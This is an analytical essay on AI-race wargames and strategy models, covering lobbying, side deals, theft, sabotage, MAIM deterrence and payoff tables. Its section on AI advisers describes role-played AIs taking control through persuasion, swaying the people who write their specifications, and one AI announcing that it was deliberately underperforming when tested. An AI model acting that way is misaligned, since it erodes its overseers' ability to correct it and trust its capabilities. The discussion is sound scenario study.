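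### Lobbying the rival's government

Companies in Intelligence Rising also appeal to governments, including the rival government. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that companies spend "a decent amount of time" persuading both the American and Chinese governments that AI and its safety are important. Most of this happens during negotiations, so a company can lobby without using either of its two actions. Some companies support their case by assigning research capacity to safety projects.

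In the game, an American company may benefit from talking to Beijing, although a race model would give it no reason to do so. The Chinese government's players usually plan research together with Tencent or Baidu, so a company that convinces them of the danger may make its competitor more careful and China less likely to attack. However, a company that explains its fears in detail risks revealing how advanced its own work is, and Washington may question its loyalty.

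The study doesn't report how often the lobbying changed what either government did. The facilitators came to think that information and lobbying aren't enough to change how AI is developed, and that someone has to change the incentives. They also want governments to employ technical staff who can form a view independently of the companies. That seems wise, since the players running those companies often praised safety and then neglected it.

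PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* relays a *New Yorker* report that OpenAI had discussed setting world leaders against each other. The feature was mainly about Sam Altman, and more than one of the people it cited accused him of habitual dishonesty. Such accusations can weaken a company's appeals to every government at once, which a facilitator could represent by lowering the company's soft power.

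### Courts, voters and the press

In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator decides the outcome of appeals to courts or voters. If a company sues over nationalization, the facilitator tests its soft power against the government's. No judge hears evidence, so a lawsuit can't force anyone to disclose documents. Forced disclosure is one of the main ways real lawsuits reveal secrets.

Voters matter at the American elections, which the facilitator decides by rolling a die and considering factors such as the economy, unrest over unemployment and foreign interference. A leak just after an election has to stay in people's minds for about four years of game time to affect the next one. AI became the deciding issue in presidential elections in only a few games, and only towards the end, so players who wanted the public to stop a race would usually have been too late.

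At a Berkeley test session of *The Endgame*, a role-play designed by D. Scott Phoenix, three of the about 40 players played "The Public". *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, an essay by a game designer who attended, describes them grumbling for two rounds and then attempting a coup against the US government. The session ended without settling whether the coup succeeded.

A coup is an unexpected use of public opinion, but the designer blames the structure of the game. Three people can't represent a population whose members vote, strike, invest and disagree with each other. To fix this, the designer considers making individual players the leaders of particular groups, such as workers or opponents of AI, or letting a large number of spectators play the public.

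The designer also likes a role from *Watch the Skies!*, an older game for large groups, in which one player runs the global news network and writes hourly bulletins based on interviews with the other players. This would help a leaker considerably, because the journalist would want the story, could ask the accused company about it, and might learn something else in the process. The facilitator would also no longer have to decide alone what the world knows.

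### The recurring safety advocate

In almost every game of Intelligence Rising, at least one party champions AI safety. Some start only halfway through, perhaps because they have begun to see where the race is going. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this advocate is often crucial in steering the game towards safer deployment, though a good ending is far from certain.

No rule assigns anyone the role of advocate. In the AI Futures session that Adler attended, by contrast, one participant was there to represent the field of AI safety. An advocate who emerges without being assigned the role is more interesting. But many players were already concerned about AI risk before the game, and the facilitators acknowledge that an advocate may simply be expressing a player's own views. Games with players who had never thought about AI risk would be a better test.

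Gruetzemacher and colleagues also suspect that some advocates were cynically seeking soft power. Under the rules, soft power can win the game and helps a company resist nationalization. A reputation for safety can therefore help a company keep control of the system that worries everyone else.

Alphabet's play in the Singapore Agreement game shows how hard it can be to tell the motives apart. Under pressure from China and the United States, Alphabet did move much of its research to safety. Its player then spent soft power marketing the company as responsible, hoping to attract more AI researchers. Later, the player cited the safety research as a reason Alphabet should be the one to build human-level AI, in breach of the agreement.

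Other teams can partly check whether a company's safety advocacy is sincere. A company that publicly assigns most of its research capacity to safety gives up progress elsewhere, which gives other teams some reason to believe it, while one that makes speeches but keeps its research secret gives them none. The facilitators recommend rigorous audits of companies that pursue radically transformative AI, but players rarely made audits a priority.

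### The AI as adviser

In the AI Futures exercise, the AI is itself a third party to human disputes. The participant who saw AI advisers exploit such disputes in "Optimal China" concluded that everyone of strategic importance needs AI advisers once they pass a certain level of capability. A leader who refused them would presumably be at a disadvantage against rivals who accepted. The AIs could effectively take control through persuasion that was very good but not yet superhuman.

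A common safeguard is to write a specification of how an AI should behave and train the AI to follow it and accept correction. An AI can undermine this safeguard by influencing the people who write the specification, since they may rewrite it to suit the AI's values. The AI could then become dangerous while still following the rules. During a power struggle inside an American AI company, it also mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions.

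The participant wasn't sure that real AI systems would be as persuasive as those in the exercises. An exercise can't settle this. If the person playing the AI persuades the other players, that only shows that a human can persuade them. If the facilitator rules that the AI has convinced a president, the result depends on what the facilitator believes about persuasion. The participant still thought it very possible that an AI could be highly persuasive while following its specification, and suggested that developers take particular care to keep AIs from gaining undue influence over their users.

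Leaders who depend on AI advice could be in trouble even if the AIs aren't extraordinarily persuasive. If the leaders already distrust each other and the AIs have aims of their own, advice that only slightly favours those aims could be enough. The leaders could also be consulting copies of the same system. At one point in "Optimal China", a single company's AIs made up more than half of all the AIs in the world.

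Some of the smaller AIs in that run could "shout warnings from the sidelines", in the words of one account. They had very little chance of reaching anyone who could act on what they knew, because the five largest groups of AIs controlled about 90% of the computing power, money and access to powerful people.

Even an AI with good intentions may have trouble being understood. In a second-hand anecdote about another session, the Western countries' AI shared human values, but the other players didn't know this. Whenever they tried to find out what it could do, it announced that it was deliberately underperforming. They were horrified and took this as proof that it was working against them. After the game, the AI's player explained that the AI had been trying to give the world a smooth transition.

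## Side deals

The main contest in these exercises is the race to build the most advanced AI. A side deal is a bargain outside that race that changes someone's choice within it. A player who can't persuade another party can offer it such a deal. For example, a government might pay a company to have its researchers work on something else, or accept payment to let a rival buy chips.

### The autonomous-weapons bargain

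The best-documented side deal in Intelligence Rising concerns autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. They are on the game's technology tree, so somebody has to research them first. American companies usually have more research capacity than the American government, so the government's players ask a company to do the work. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the company's team debates the request and sometimes refuses. In "quite a few games", however, American companies agree in exchange for resources or, according to the preprint, concessions on policy. They often do the work in secret.

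The published accounts don't specify what players gave in return for a deal in any particular game. Elsewhere in the study, American governments issue more visas to AI researchers and promise favourable regulation, and they could offer either in return.

Late in the game, companies can bargain with the state almost as equals because they have at least as much research capacity and cash to put into AI. The government has few substitutes for a company's researchers, while the company can manage without another grant. Under the 2020 rules, players rolled one die per unit of research talent. If a single 5 or 6 were enough to develop the weapons, a government using two units of its own would succeed 56% of the time, and a company using six would succeed 91% of the time.

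The company would lose a turn's work from those six units, and that work is worth more the closer the company is to radically transformative AI. The company should therefore ask for more in return as the game goes on. The government's main alternative is a takeover, which has to pass extra checks by the facilitators, so the company's bargaining power depends partly on their rulings.

The bargain diverts research from more capable AI, though the payment may later speed that research up. It also adds to the government's military strength. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider autonomous weapons inherently destabilising, even early in a game. They noticed that building up military power was sometimes less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because states have to build up their militaries in the open. Secret weapons research loses that advantage, since a rival that discovers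 it has to guess what else the government is hiding.

The subject of this bargain came from the designers, who put autonomous weapons on the technology tree. Players had to work out the terms, and no rule required companies to object. The real dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic in February 2026 was partly over Anthropic's refusal to allow its AI to be used in fully autonomous weapons. In the games, governments often pay for a company's cooperation, whereas the Pentagon threatened Anthropic.

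### Paying for safety research

Companies in Intelligence Rising also try to get governments to pay for safety research. They first put most of their research capacity into unlocking more powerful AI, sometimes in secret. As they approach radically transformative AI, they rush to fill the gaps in their safety work and urge others to contribute while they prepare to deploy. This timing gives them leverage, because a government that refuses to pay may face an unsafe deployment.

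A company that expects the government to help with safety work has a reason to neglect it until the help arrives. If the work takes six units of research and the company thinks the government will eventually contribute four, waiting saves the company four units that it can use to get ahead. A government could weaken this incentive by offering help early and only to companies that have already done part of the work.

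Paying for the research also doesn't guarantee the company will wait for the results, since no team in these games delayed deployment over imminent safety concerns. A government that wants a delay would have to make it a condition of the payment.

### Pooled cyber defence

Late in the game, one bloc often leads in AI research while the other leads in cyber power, so the bloc with the better AI has to protect it from theft. A company and a government can spend an action to pool their cyber power and defend together against an expected attack.

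Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that an attack can succeed even if the defenders' pooled cyber power matches the attacker's, because the result depends on dice. They don't give the odds, but a made-up rule shows how much pooling could help. Each side rolls one die per point of cyber power, a 5 or 6 is a success, and the attacker needs more successes than the defender. An attacker with six points would beat a company with three about 63% of the time. If the company's government also has three points and they pool them, the attacker's chance falls to about 38%. An attacker that can try twice would still have about a 62% chance of succeeding at least once.

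Pooling should be easier to sustain than the weapons bargain because both partners benefit at once from the same defence, so neither has to trust the other to keep its side of the deal later. It could still cause friction, because a government that defends a company's servers would probably need some access to them, and American companies in these games often hide their work from their government.

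### Trades between rivals

Rivals have more to gain from a side deal than allies do, but detailed terms are rare. Contrary Research's sample actions for its simulation include the United States offering China joint red-teaming, in which experts attack an AI system to find its weaknesses, in exchange for information about China's computing power. This is a suggestion to players, so it isn't evidence that anyone made such a deal.

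In the AI Futures Project's exercise, China wanted a share of the future benefits of AI in return for accepting a pause. That share, like a guarantee for the loser of the race, depends on the winner keeping its word. Territory may be even harder to trade. Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that states in conflict would give up their current aims for an agreement on AI. They mention Russia's attempts to annex territory, China's claim to Taiwan and the conflict between the two Koreas, but leave open whether the dangers of AI could change those governments' calculations.

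In the Singapore Agreement game, the American team undermined a larger deal by making a side deal to ignore Alphabet's research on cyber weapons. The Americans had given up their oversight without a way to check that Alphabet was doing the research they wanted.

### What makes a deal hold

A side deal needs two parties that each have something the other wants. The minor teams in early versions of Intelligence Rising had little to offer, and in "Optimal China" the American leaders were unworried and valued nothing the Chinese government had.

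Whichever side delivers first, the company building the weapons or the government paying for them, has to trust the other to follow through. No court can enforce a secret promise between a president and a foreign leader, so each side needs another reason to keep its word.

One such reason is the prospect of further trade. Imagine two parties that exchange favours every turn. Each favour costs the giver 1 and is worth 3 to the receiver, so both gain 2 per turn. A party that accepts a favour and gives nothing gains 3 that turn, but its partner never trades with it again. If the chance of another turn is always p, honest trade is worth 2/(1 − p) in total, so cheating doesn't pay as long as

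2/(1 − p) ≥ 3, or p ≥ 1/3.

When another turn is likely, both parties to a deal have a good reason to deliver, because they may want to trade again. That reason disappears as radically transformative AI gets close, because the winner may no longer need its partner. If both know which turn is the last, they should expect each other to cheat then. Neither then has anything to lose by cheating in the turn before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier turn, back to the first. Real players are seldom that calculating, but they still have less future trade to lose by breaking a deal made late in the game.

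Secrecy makes some deals easier to reach, because a company can build weapons without public criticism and a government can offer a concession that voters would dislike. It also makes them harder to keep, because if one side cheats, the other can't complain in public without revealing its own part. Both sides also have to worry about hackers and leaks.

### Export permission for a price

The US government limits sales of advanced AI chips to China partly to slow a rival in the AI race, so a payment for relaxing those limits is a real-world side deal. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip designed to meet earlier export limits. The administration reversed this decision three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from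 certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Nvidia reported later that month that the government had not written the arrangement into a regulation.

Trump then agreed to sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip, the H200, after months of lobbying by the company's Jensen Huang. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, officials consider each export application separately, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number that go to American customers for domestic use. Sales must not reduce the production capacity available to American customers, Chinese buyers have to follow compliance procedures, and independent testers in the United States have to check the chips.

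The government's price is a 25% tariff, which it collects when the chips arrive in the United States from Taiwan on their way to China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the government charges an import tariff instead.

The H200 deal did not guarantee that China would let the chips in. In July 2026, a senior Commerce Department official told Congress that exports so far had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). By August, Beijing was approving imports case by case. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that Chinese companies had to keep most of the chips the US allowed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland.

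Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the Hopper family, which includes the H200, in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A 25% tariff on that amount would come to about $600 million. In November the company said, without explaining why, that it had stopped shipping these chips and had no current plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, while several large Chinese internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

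Beijing wants to depend less on American technology, but Chinese companies need more computing power. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government and its AI company usually act as one, so a facilitator might let this sale go through as soon as Washington approved it. The real-world deal suggests that a sale to a Chinese company in the game should also require the Chinese government's approval.

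### Chips and minerals

Under a larger bargain between the two governments, Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps supplying critical minerals. According to The Business Times' *Trump hails ‘great’ ties with Xi, downplays Nvidia scandal*, this bargain was part of the trade truce Trump and Xi reached in 2025 and later extended.

Each government delivers its side of the bargain continuously, so each can punish the other by holding something back. That protects the bargain as long as both expect it to continue, but by November 2026 the bargain was under strain. American officials complained that rare earths were arriving too slowly and in smaller quantities than expected. The Commerce Department then published interim rules to restrict China's remote access to advanced chips in foreign data centres. If those rules also cover licensed H200s, they could stop Chinese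 companies from using the chips that Beijing makes them keep abroad.

China threatened countermeasures. The Straits Times reported in *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* that China's suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire in late November. The truce runs until 10 January 2027. Because that date is so close, each side has less future trade to lose by breaking the bargain, unless it expects another extension.

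### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 2026 is harder to classify because only one side's promises are explicit. Trump signed it with leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The companies promised four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor what their models can do and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
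- an external auditor or evaluator
- an independent board committee that oversees the whole process

The government promises nothing in these four layers. The companies may have hoped for light regulation in return, and Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the result that way, using Trump's term "self-policing". But according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the accord acknowledges that its measures could later become law.

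Signing together could still change how the six companies compete. A company that spends time and money on audits falls behind rivals that don't, but by less if they all do the same. However, none of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord also doesn't set up a government-appointed auditor or require a single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies are to meet regularly to develop common standards.

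On 3 December, administration officials and the companies set the first deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and each aims to have its board committee review compliance by then. Because each company's auditors report to a committee of its own board, a company could fail its audit without its competitors finding out.

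## Theft, sabotage and attacks on the leader

A team that can't buy what its rival has may try to steal or destroy it. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race without theft or sabotage, in which each team keeps its capability throughout and a weaker team can win only by taking fewer precautions. In the exercises, a leader can lose years of research in a single turn and may then lose the race.

In the model, when all capabilities are public, the strongest team sets its safety at Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.6, its safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. If the runner-up openly steals enough research to cut the lead to 0.2, the leader must lower its safety to 0.2 to stay ahead, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. If the leader doesn't notice the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.6, and the runner-up can win with any safety level below 0.4. If the runner-up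 chooses a level just below 0.4, the chance of disaster is a little over 60%.

### Theft of models and research

Gruetzemacher and colleagues list the theft of model weights or research secrets among the most common events in all their games. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns during training. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it.

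Early in a game, teams use cyber power mostly to spy on or sabotage research. Governments do this more often than companies. In one example, the Chinese government secretly breaks into Alphabet's systems, monitors its research and copies some of it. Teams then build up more cyber power, which often decides the game near the end. Occasionally a team gets so far ahead in cyber power that the game ends before anyone builds radically transformative AI. More often, the team with more cyber power steals what its rival has developed.

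Late thefts do the most damage because the thief gets everything the victim has learned so far. A rival with a 20% chance of breaking in each turn has a 67% chance of succeeding at least once in five turns, and a theft on the last turn can capture the results of all five. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe players who had neglected security and discovered near the end that their whole effort might have been wasted. Their neglect is understandable, because a team has only two actions per turn and defence brings no visible benefit until somebody attacks.

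A bloc that is behind in research has more to gain from theft than the leader does, which may partly explain why one bloc so often leads in cyber power while the other leads in research. The rules also encourage teams to build cyber power, because teams can win on their cyber-power score and the technology tree includes autonomous cyber weapons. In the Singapore Agreement game, China's player had planned to build up AI research but switched to cyber power in the first turn, partly because China started with five points and the United States with four.

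A theft on the final turn can put the two blocs level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues have seen this lead to attacks and to negotiations. Sometimes nobody reacts and both blocs deploy their systems. The thief's system should probably have worse odds of being safe, because the thief has had little time to adapt its safety research to a system it didn't build.

In most sessions of the AI Futures Project's exercise, the theft happens before play begins. The designers chose this, so it isn't evidence that players would have attempted the theft themselves.

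### From discovery to attack

The runner-up has to find out how far ahead the leader is before it can attack. It may learn this from the leader's published research or from spies who find a secret project. In one of the study's examples, China and Tencent learn that Alphabet is pursuing radically transformative AI and launch a joint cyber operation. They want to halt the work or, failing that, be ready to steal the technology if Alphabet succeeds. In another, the United States, with Microsoft's help, attacks a secret Tencent project.

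The runner-up can also use armed force. Many players seemed to think cyberattacks violated fewer norms, but some games ended in open war, and states used nuclear weapons in a few of those.

The facilitators explain attacks on the leader by arguing that the first state to get radically transformative AI will probably gain a decisive advantage over all others, or at least appear to. Without a treaty that guarantees its autonomy, a state that is behind may see the leader's deployment as a threat to its existence and feel justified in launching a very risky attack.

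Suppose a successful attack restores an even race, worth 50 to the runner-up, and a failed one leads to a war that leaves it with nothing. If the runner-up expects to keep only 5 under a dominant rival, attacking is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 10%. If a guarantee would leave it with 40, the chance would have to be above 80%. Because the runner-up acts on what it believes, fear of domination may lead it to attack a leader that has no plans to dominate anyone.

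States also attack because they think the leader's AI is unsafe, as China sometimes did when American companies neglected safety. A guarantee of autonomy would not remove this motive, because an AI that had escaped its developer's control might not keep the developer's promises.

China's attack on Alphabet in the Singapore Agreement game shows how quickly discovery can lead to war. Alphabet was still one step short of artificial general intelligence, and the American team had already used both of its actions. An American player realized only later that he could have asked the facilitator to let him send the military into Alphabet.

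China spent three points of hard power on the attack and seven points of cyber power on damaging Alphabet's servers and blocking an American military response. Alphabet's player was shocked, because neither government had punished the companies outside the agreement for similar research. The attack left Alphabet with one unit of research talent for its final attempt, which failed. If that unit gave Alphabet one die and it needed to roll a 5 or a 6, its chance of success was one in three.

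China's player later wrote that the attack protected international security but also served to weaken the United States. A state that attacks a dangerous project can have both motives, and its rivals have little reason to believe it when it cites only security.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that military conflict never improved a game's outcome. It reduced the number of working data centres and researchers, destroyed safety research, and gave the surviving developers a strong reason to rush deployment. The Singapore Agreement game is a partial exception, because China still took years to check its system before fully deploying it.

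### Taiwan and the supply of chips

When players use military force before the final stage of Intelligence Rising, they usually do so over Taiwan. In about a third of the most recent games, computing power was the main reason for China's actions there, and the Chinese military invaded to seize the factories of the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. In other cases, China blockaded the island's exports.

Both moves slowed American AI research without stopping it. Developers kept the chips they already had and could still buy more from factories elsewhere, though the facilitators expected TSMC's planned American factories to have much less capacity than those in Taiwan. The United States usually had to respond, and even a contained conflict reduced global stability and increased mistrust. Gruetzemacher and colleagues therefore describe Taiwan as important but not a "game changer".

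An invasion can help China more than a blockade does, because a facilitator may let it restart the captured factories and use the chips itself. That ruling seems generous, since the factories depend on foreign suppliers, including ASML, whose governments have no teams in the game. If the Netherlands and Japan had players, they could refuse to supply parts, and the invasion might leave everyone with fewer chips.

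### The data-centre strikes

In the AI Futures Project's "Optimal China" run, the missile strikes on data centres made Taiwan's monthly output a larger share of the world's remaining computing power. After such strikes, that output could also determine which country had the most computing power.

Suppose the world's AI chips equal 24 months of Taiwan's production, with 18 months' worth in the United States and 6 in China. If China captured all of Taiwan's output and the United States got no new chips, China would need 12 months to draw level. If strikes also destroyed 80% of the chips in each country, the United States would have 3.6 months' worth left and China 1.2, so China could draw level in 2.4 months. The run began about nine months before superintelligence, so capturing Taiwan's output would be too slow on its own but fast enough when combined with the strikes.

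The United States would also have more reason to fight for the island. If it received all of Taiwan's output for those 2.4 months instead, it would go from having three times as many chips as China to five times as many. Without the strikes, it would reach only 3.4 times as many.

An attack meant to slow the race could therefore set off a struggle over Taiwan. The example assumes that the factories survive and that the strikes hit both countries equally hard. The participant who described the run didn't say who launched the missiles or whose data centres they hit. If the missiles had destroyed 80% of the American chips and none of the Chinese ones, China would have taken the lead at once.

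### Sabotage as deterrence

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of such attacks to prevent a race. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state tries to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project before it succeeds. A state that expects this has little reason to try. Unlike nuclear deterrence, which relies on the threat of retaliation after an attack, MAIM relies on the threat of sabotage before a rival finishes building the technology.

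*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how sabotage could escalate from cyberattacks and tampering with models to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. The paper cites precedents including Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and cyberattacks on the nuclear programmes of Iran and North Korea. These cases make sabotage attempts more plausible, but none of those governments could have responded with a large nuclear attack on the United States, as China could.

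The games support the claim that a state will attack rather than let its rival win, but they offer much less support for the claim that fear of an attack will make the leader stop. Leaders in Intelligence Rising kept going even though the facilitators came to regard cyberattacks as a predictable response. However, a game in which the leader held back out of fear would contain no attack, so the facilitators might not have recognized it as deterrence. Teams also choose their actions simultaneously and can keep them secret, which makes it hard to issue a clear warning and wait for a response.

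Adding sabotage to a race model does not necessarily produce deterrence. In a model published by RAND, states choose only whether to accelerate, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) lets the United States and China sabotage each other. Root's simplest version is a prisoner's dilemma. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. The possibility of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry even less stable. Cooperation becomes more plausible when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology. The argument by Hendrycks and colleagues requires the threat of sabotage to make states hold back, but in Root's simplest version states carry out the sabotage.

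A strong objection to MAIM is that neither state can reliably see how close the other is to superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a government may mistake an ordinary project for a bid for dominance and attack it, or miss a real breakthrough until it is too late.

Both errors can be common even if a state has good spies. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a rival is close to superintelligence, and the spies raise the alarm in 90% of cases where it is close and in 10% of cases where it isn't. When they raise the alarm, the chance that the rival is close is only 32%, so a government that attacks on every alarm will be wrong about two times in three. It could wait for stronger evidence, but then it would miss more breakthroughs.

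Satellites can help find data centres, but they can't show that researchers have found a much better algorithm. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised American policymakers in January 2025 because it needed far less money and infrastructure than comparable American models. If progress comes in sudden jumps, a government may also have very little time to stop a breakthrough after detecting it.

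Better spying would reduce these errors, but a spy who can measure a rival's progress may also be able to steal the research. In the example from Intelligence Rising, China monitors Alphabet's work and copies it in the same operation. The company would have no way to know whether China wanted to keep the balance or overtake Alphabet.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognized part of the problem and called for ways to distinguish destabilising projects from data centres that only run consumer services. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence. The games make their first claim fairly convincing. But the impulse exists whether or not states can see rivals' projects clearly, and the stabilising measures would work only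 if states could agree on what they were seeing. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* questions whether they could even define red lines that each could monitor.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues want developers to secure their systems against theft because a late theft could start a war. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other covert sabotage, deterrence would rest on the threat of missile strikes alone. A government would then have to choose between bombing a project and letting it continue.

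Some researchers at RAND would rather give states less reason to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry more resilient, which would lower the chance that an attack achieves anything. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. In the example of the runner-up's decision, assurances raise the amount the runner-up expects to keep if it loses the race. Raising that amount from 5 to 20 would mean an attack needs a 40% chance of success instead of 10%, and a more resilient leader would make that chance harder to reach.

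## What the moves have in common and what they change in the models

Assurances make an attack on the leader less attractive by changing the attacker's payoffs, and resilience does so by protecting the leader's capabilities. The moves that players made in the exercises also differ in what they change. Each mainly changes who the players are, their information, their payoffs or their capabilities, and most change something else as well.

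| Move | Main change | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nationalization or partnership | Players: a state and a company act as one | Capabilities, if they pool research; hostility between states |
| Joint project or agreement to slow down | Players in a joint project, payoffs in an agreement | Information, through inspections |
| Coalition of middle powers | Players: states outside the race join the game | Payoffs, through penalties; capabilities, through embargoes |
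| Leak or appeal to a third party | Information | Players, if the third party acts |
| Side deal | Payoffs | Capabilities, if one side pays in chips or research |
| Theft | Information | Capabilities, because the thief can use what it took |
| Sabotage or armed attack | Capabilities | Payoffs, if the threat alone deters racing |

The moves in the last two rows are easy to misread in an exercise report. A team that copies a rival's model gets the model and also learns how advanced the rival is. An attack on a data centre makes the leader less capable, but Hendrycks and colleagues want states to rely on the threat of sabotage. If no state carries out the threat, it changes only the payoff from racing.

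Every move also gives somebody a new action, but a modeller can often leave out the action and represent only its result. To study how a takeover affects safety, for example, a modeller needs to change the number of teams and how they feel about each other, but doesn't need to include Congress or the courts.

### A penalty for racing

In the two-state race, each state gets 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. Suppose a coalition can impose a cost p on any state that races. Racing used to gain a state 1 whatever its rival did. It now gains 1 − p, so restraint is dominant once p exceeds 1. With p = 1.5, the payoffs are:

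| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |

Both states hold back, and the coalition never has to punish anyone. A smaller penalty can be worse than none. With p = 0.5, both states still race, and each gets 1.5 instead of 2.

The calculation assumes that the coalition can see who is racing. If it detects a racer with probability d, the expected penalty is dp, so a penalty of 1.5 works only if d is above two thirds. False accusations weaken the deterrent further, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to hold back. If the coalition wrongly punishes a restrained state with probability f, restraint is dominant only when (d − f)p exceeds 1. With 90% detection and p = 1.5, the coalition must wrongly punish restrained states less than about 23% of the time.

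The coalition must also be willing to punish. A trade sanction hurts the racer but doesn't undo the racing, so once a state has raced, the members would lose trade and get little in return. If both states expect the members to back down, they will treat p as zero. Sabotage can be more credible because it stops the project that the saboteur fears. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* adds that a sabotage regime is stable only if each side has enough visibility and ability to sabotage. In the table, visibility determines d and the ability to sabotage determines p, and both can change. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that large projects might use many AIs to fix flaws in their own software, which would reduce p for cyberattacks as the race went on.

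A final difficulty is that the penalty p has to be as large as whatever a state gains by racing. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, doubt that any realistic commitment between states could change the relative payoffs when survival is at stake. If a government thinks that losing the race would end its independence, the difference between 1 and 2 in the table represents a much greater loss than a tariff would cause.

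### A binding promise to pay

Side payments can have the same effect without punishing anyone. Suppose each state is bound to pay the other t if the other holds back. If both hold back, the payments cancel and each gets 3. If only A races, A pays B, so A gets 4 − t and B gets 1 + t. If both race, nobody pays. Holding back earns a state t whatever its rival does, so restraint is again dominant once t exceeds 1. With t = 1.5:

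| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **A races** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

Unlike a penalty, a payment destroys nothing. The two payoffs in each cell add up to the same total as in the original table.

If only A is bound to pay, B holds back to collect the money, and A races because nobody is paying it to stop. Each gets 2.5, which is better for both than a full race, but one state is still racing. A payment restrains only the party that receives it, which is a warning about the bargains in the exercises, where usually only one party was paid to change course, as when a government bought a company's help with weapons.

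With payments of this size, each state would volunteer to be bound. Binding itself raises a state's payoff from 2 to 2.5 if its rival isn't bound, and from 2.5 to 3 if its rival is. The states therefore have no trouble agreeing. The only difficulties are detecting who has raced and making them pay. Detection matters just as it did for the penalty, because a state that races unnoticed still collects, and dt has to exceed 1.

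Enforcement is harder still. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a deal in which the United States and China agree to share the benefits of superintelligence, whichever country develops it first. Each might prefer a guaranteed 20% of future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of them, so both could gain by signing. But like any guarantee for the loser, the deal has to bind the winner in advance. Depositing something with a third country might help, if the winner would still want it and couldn't just take it back.

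### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

Both calculations start from a prisoner's dilemma and add something to it. Katzke and Futerman argue that the payoffs in that dilemma are wrong. In their view, a state that raced to superintelligence would risk war with its rival and losing control of its own AI. Even if the project succeeded, whoever controlled the AI could overwhelm the state's political institutions. A state that sees these dangers should prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

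They call this a trust dilemma. In their example, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table fits this description only if the column player's payoff comes first.) Mutual restraint is now an equilibrium, but so is mutual racing, because a state that expects its rival to race does better by racing too.

If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability r, holding back is worth 10r and racing is worth 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r. The state should therefore hold back if r is above one ninth, about 11%. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be far from perfect and still be enough, although the threshold is low because they chose a large reward for mutual restraint.

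A coalition could also create a trust dilemma by accident if it punishes a racer only when the other state has held back, as it might when enforcing a treaty. With p = 1.5, a lone racer gets 2.5, but two racers still get 2 each. Restraint is no longer dominant, and a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to hold back too. The coalition would do better to punish both racers, though this would be politically awkward if one of them was only responding to the other.

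The distinction also separates fines from inspections in a treaty. A fine changes payoffs, while an inspection, in Katzke and Futerman's account, leaves them unchanged and gives each state confidence that the other is complying. In a trust dilemma, that confidence is enough for both to comply. But in the two-state race, a state that knows its rival is holding back still gains by racing, unless the discovery that it is racing leads to a response.

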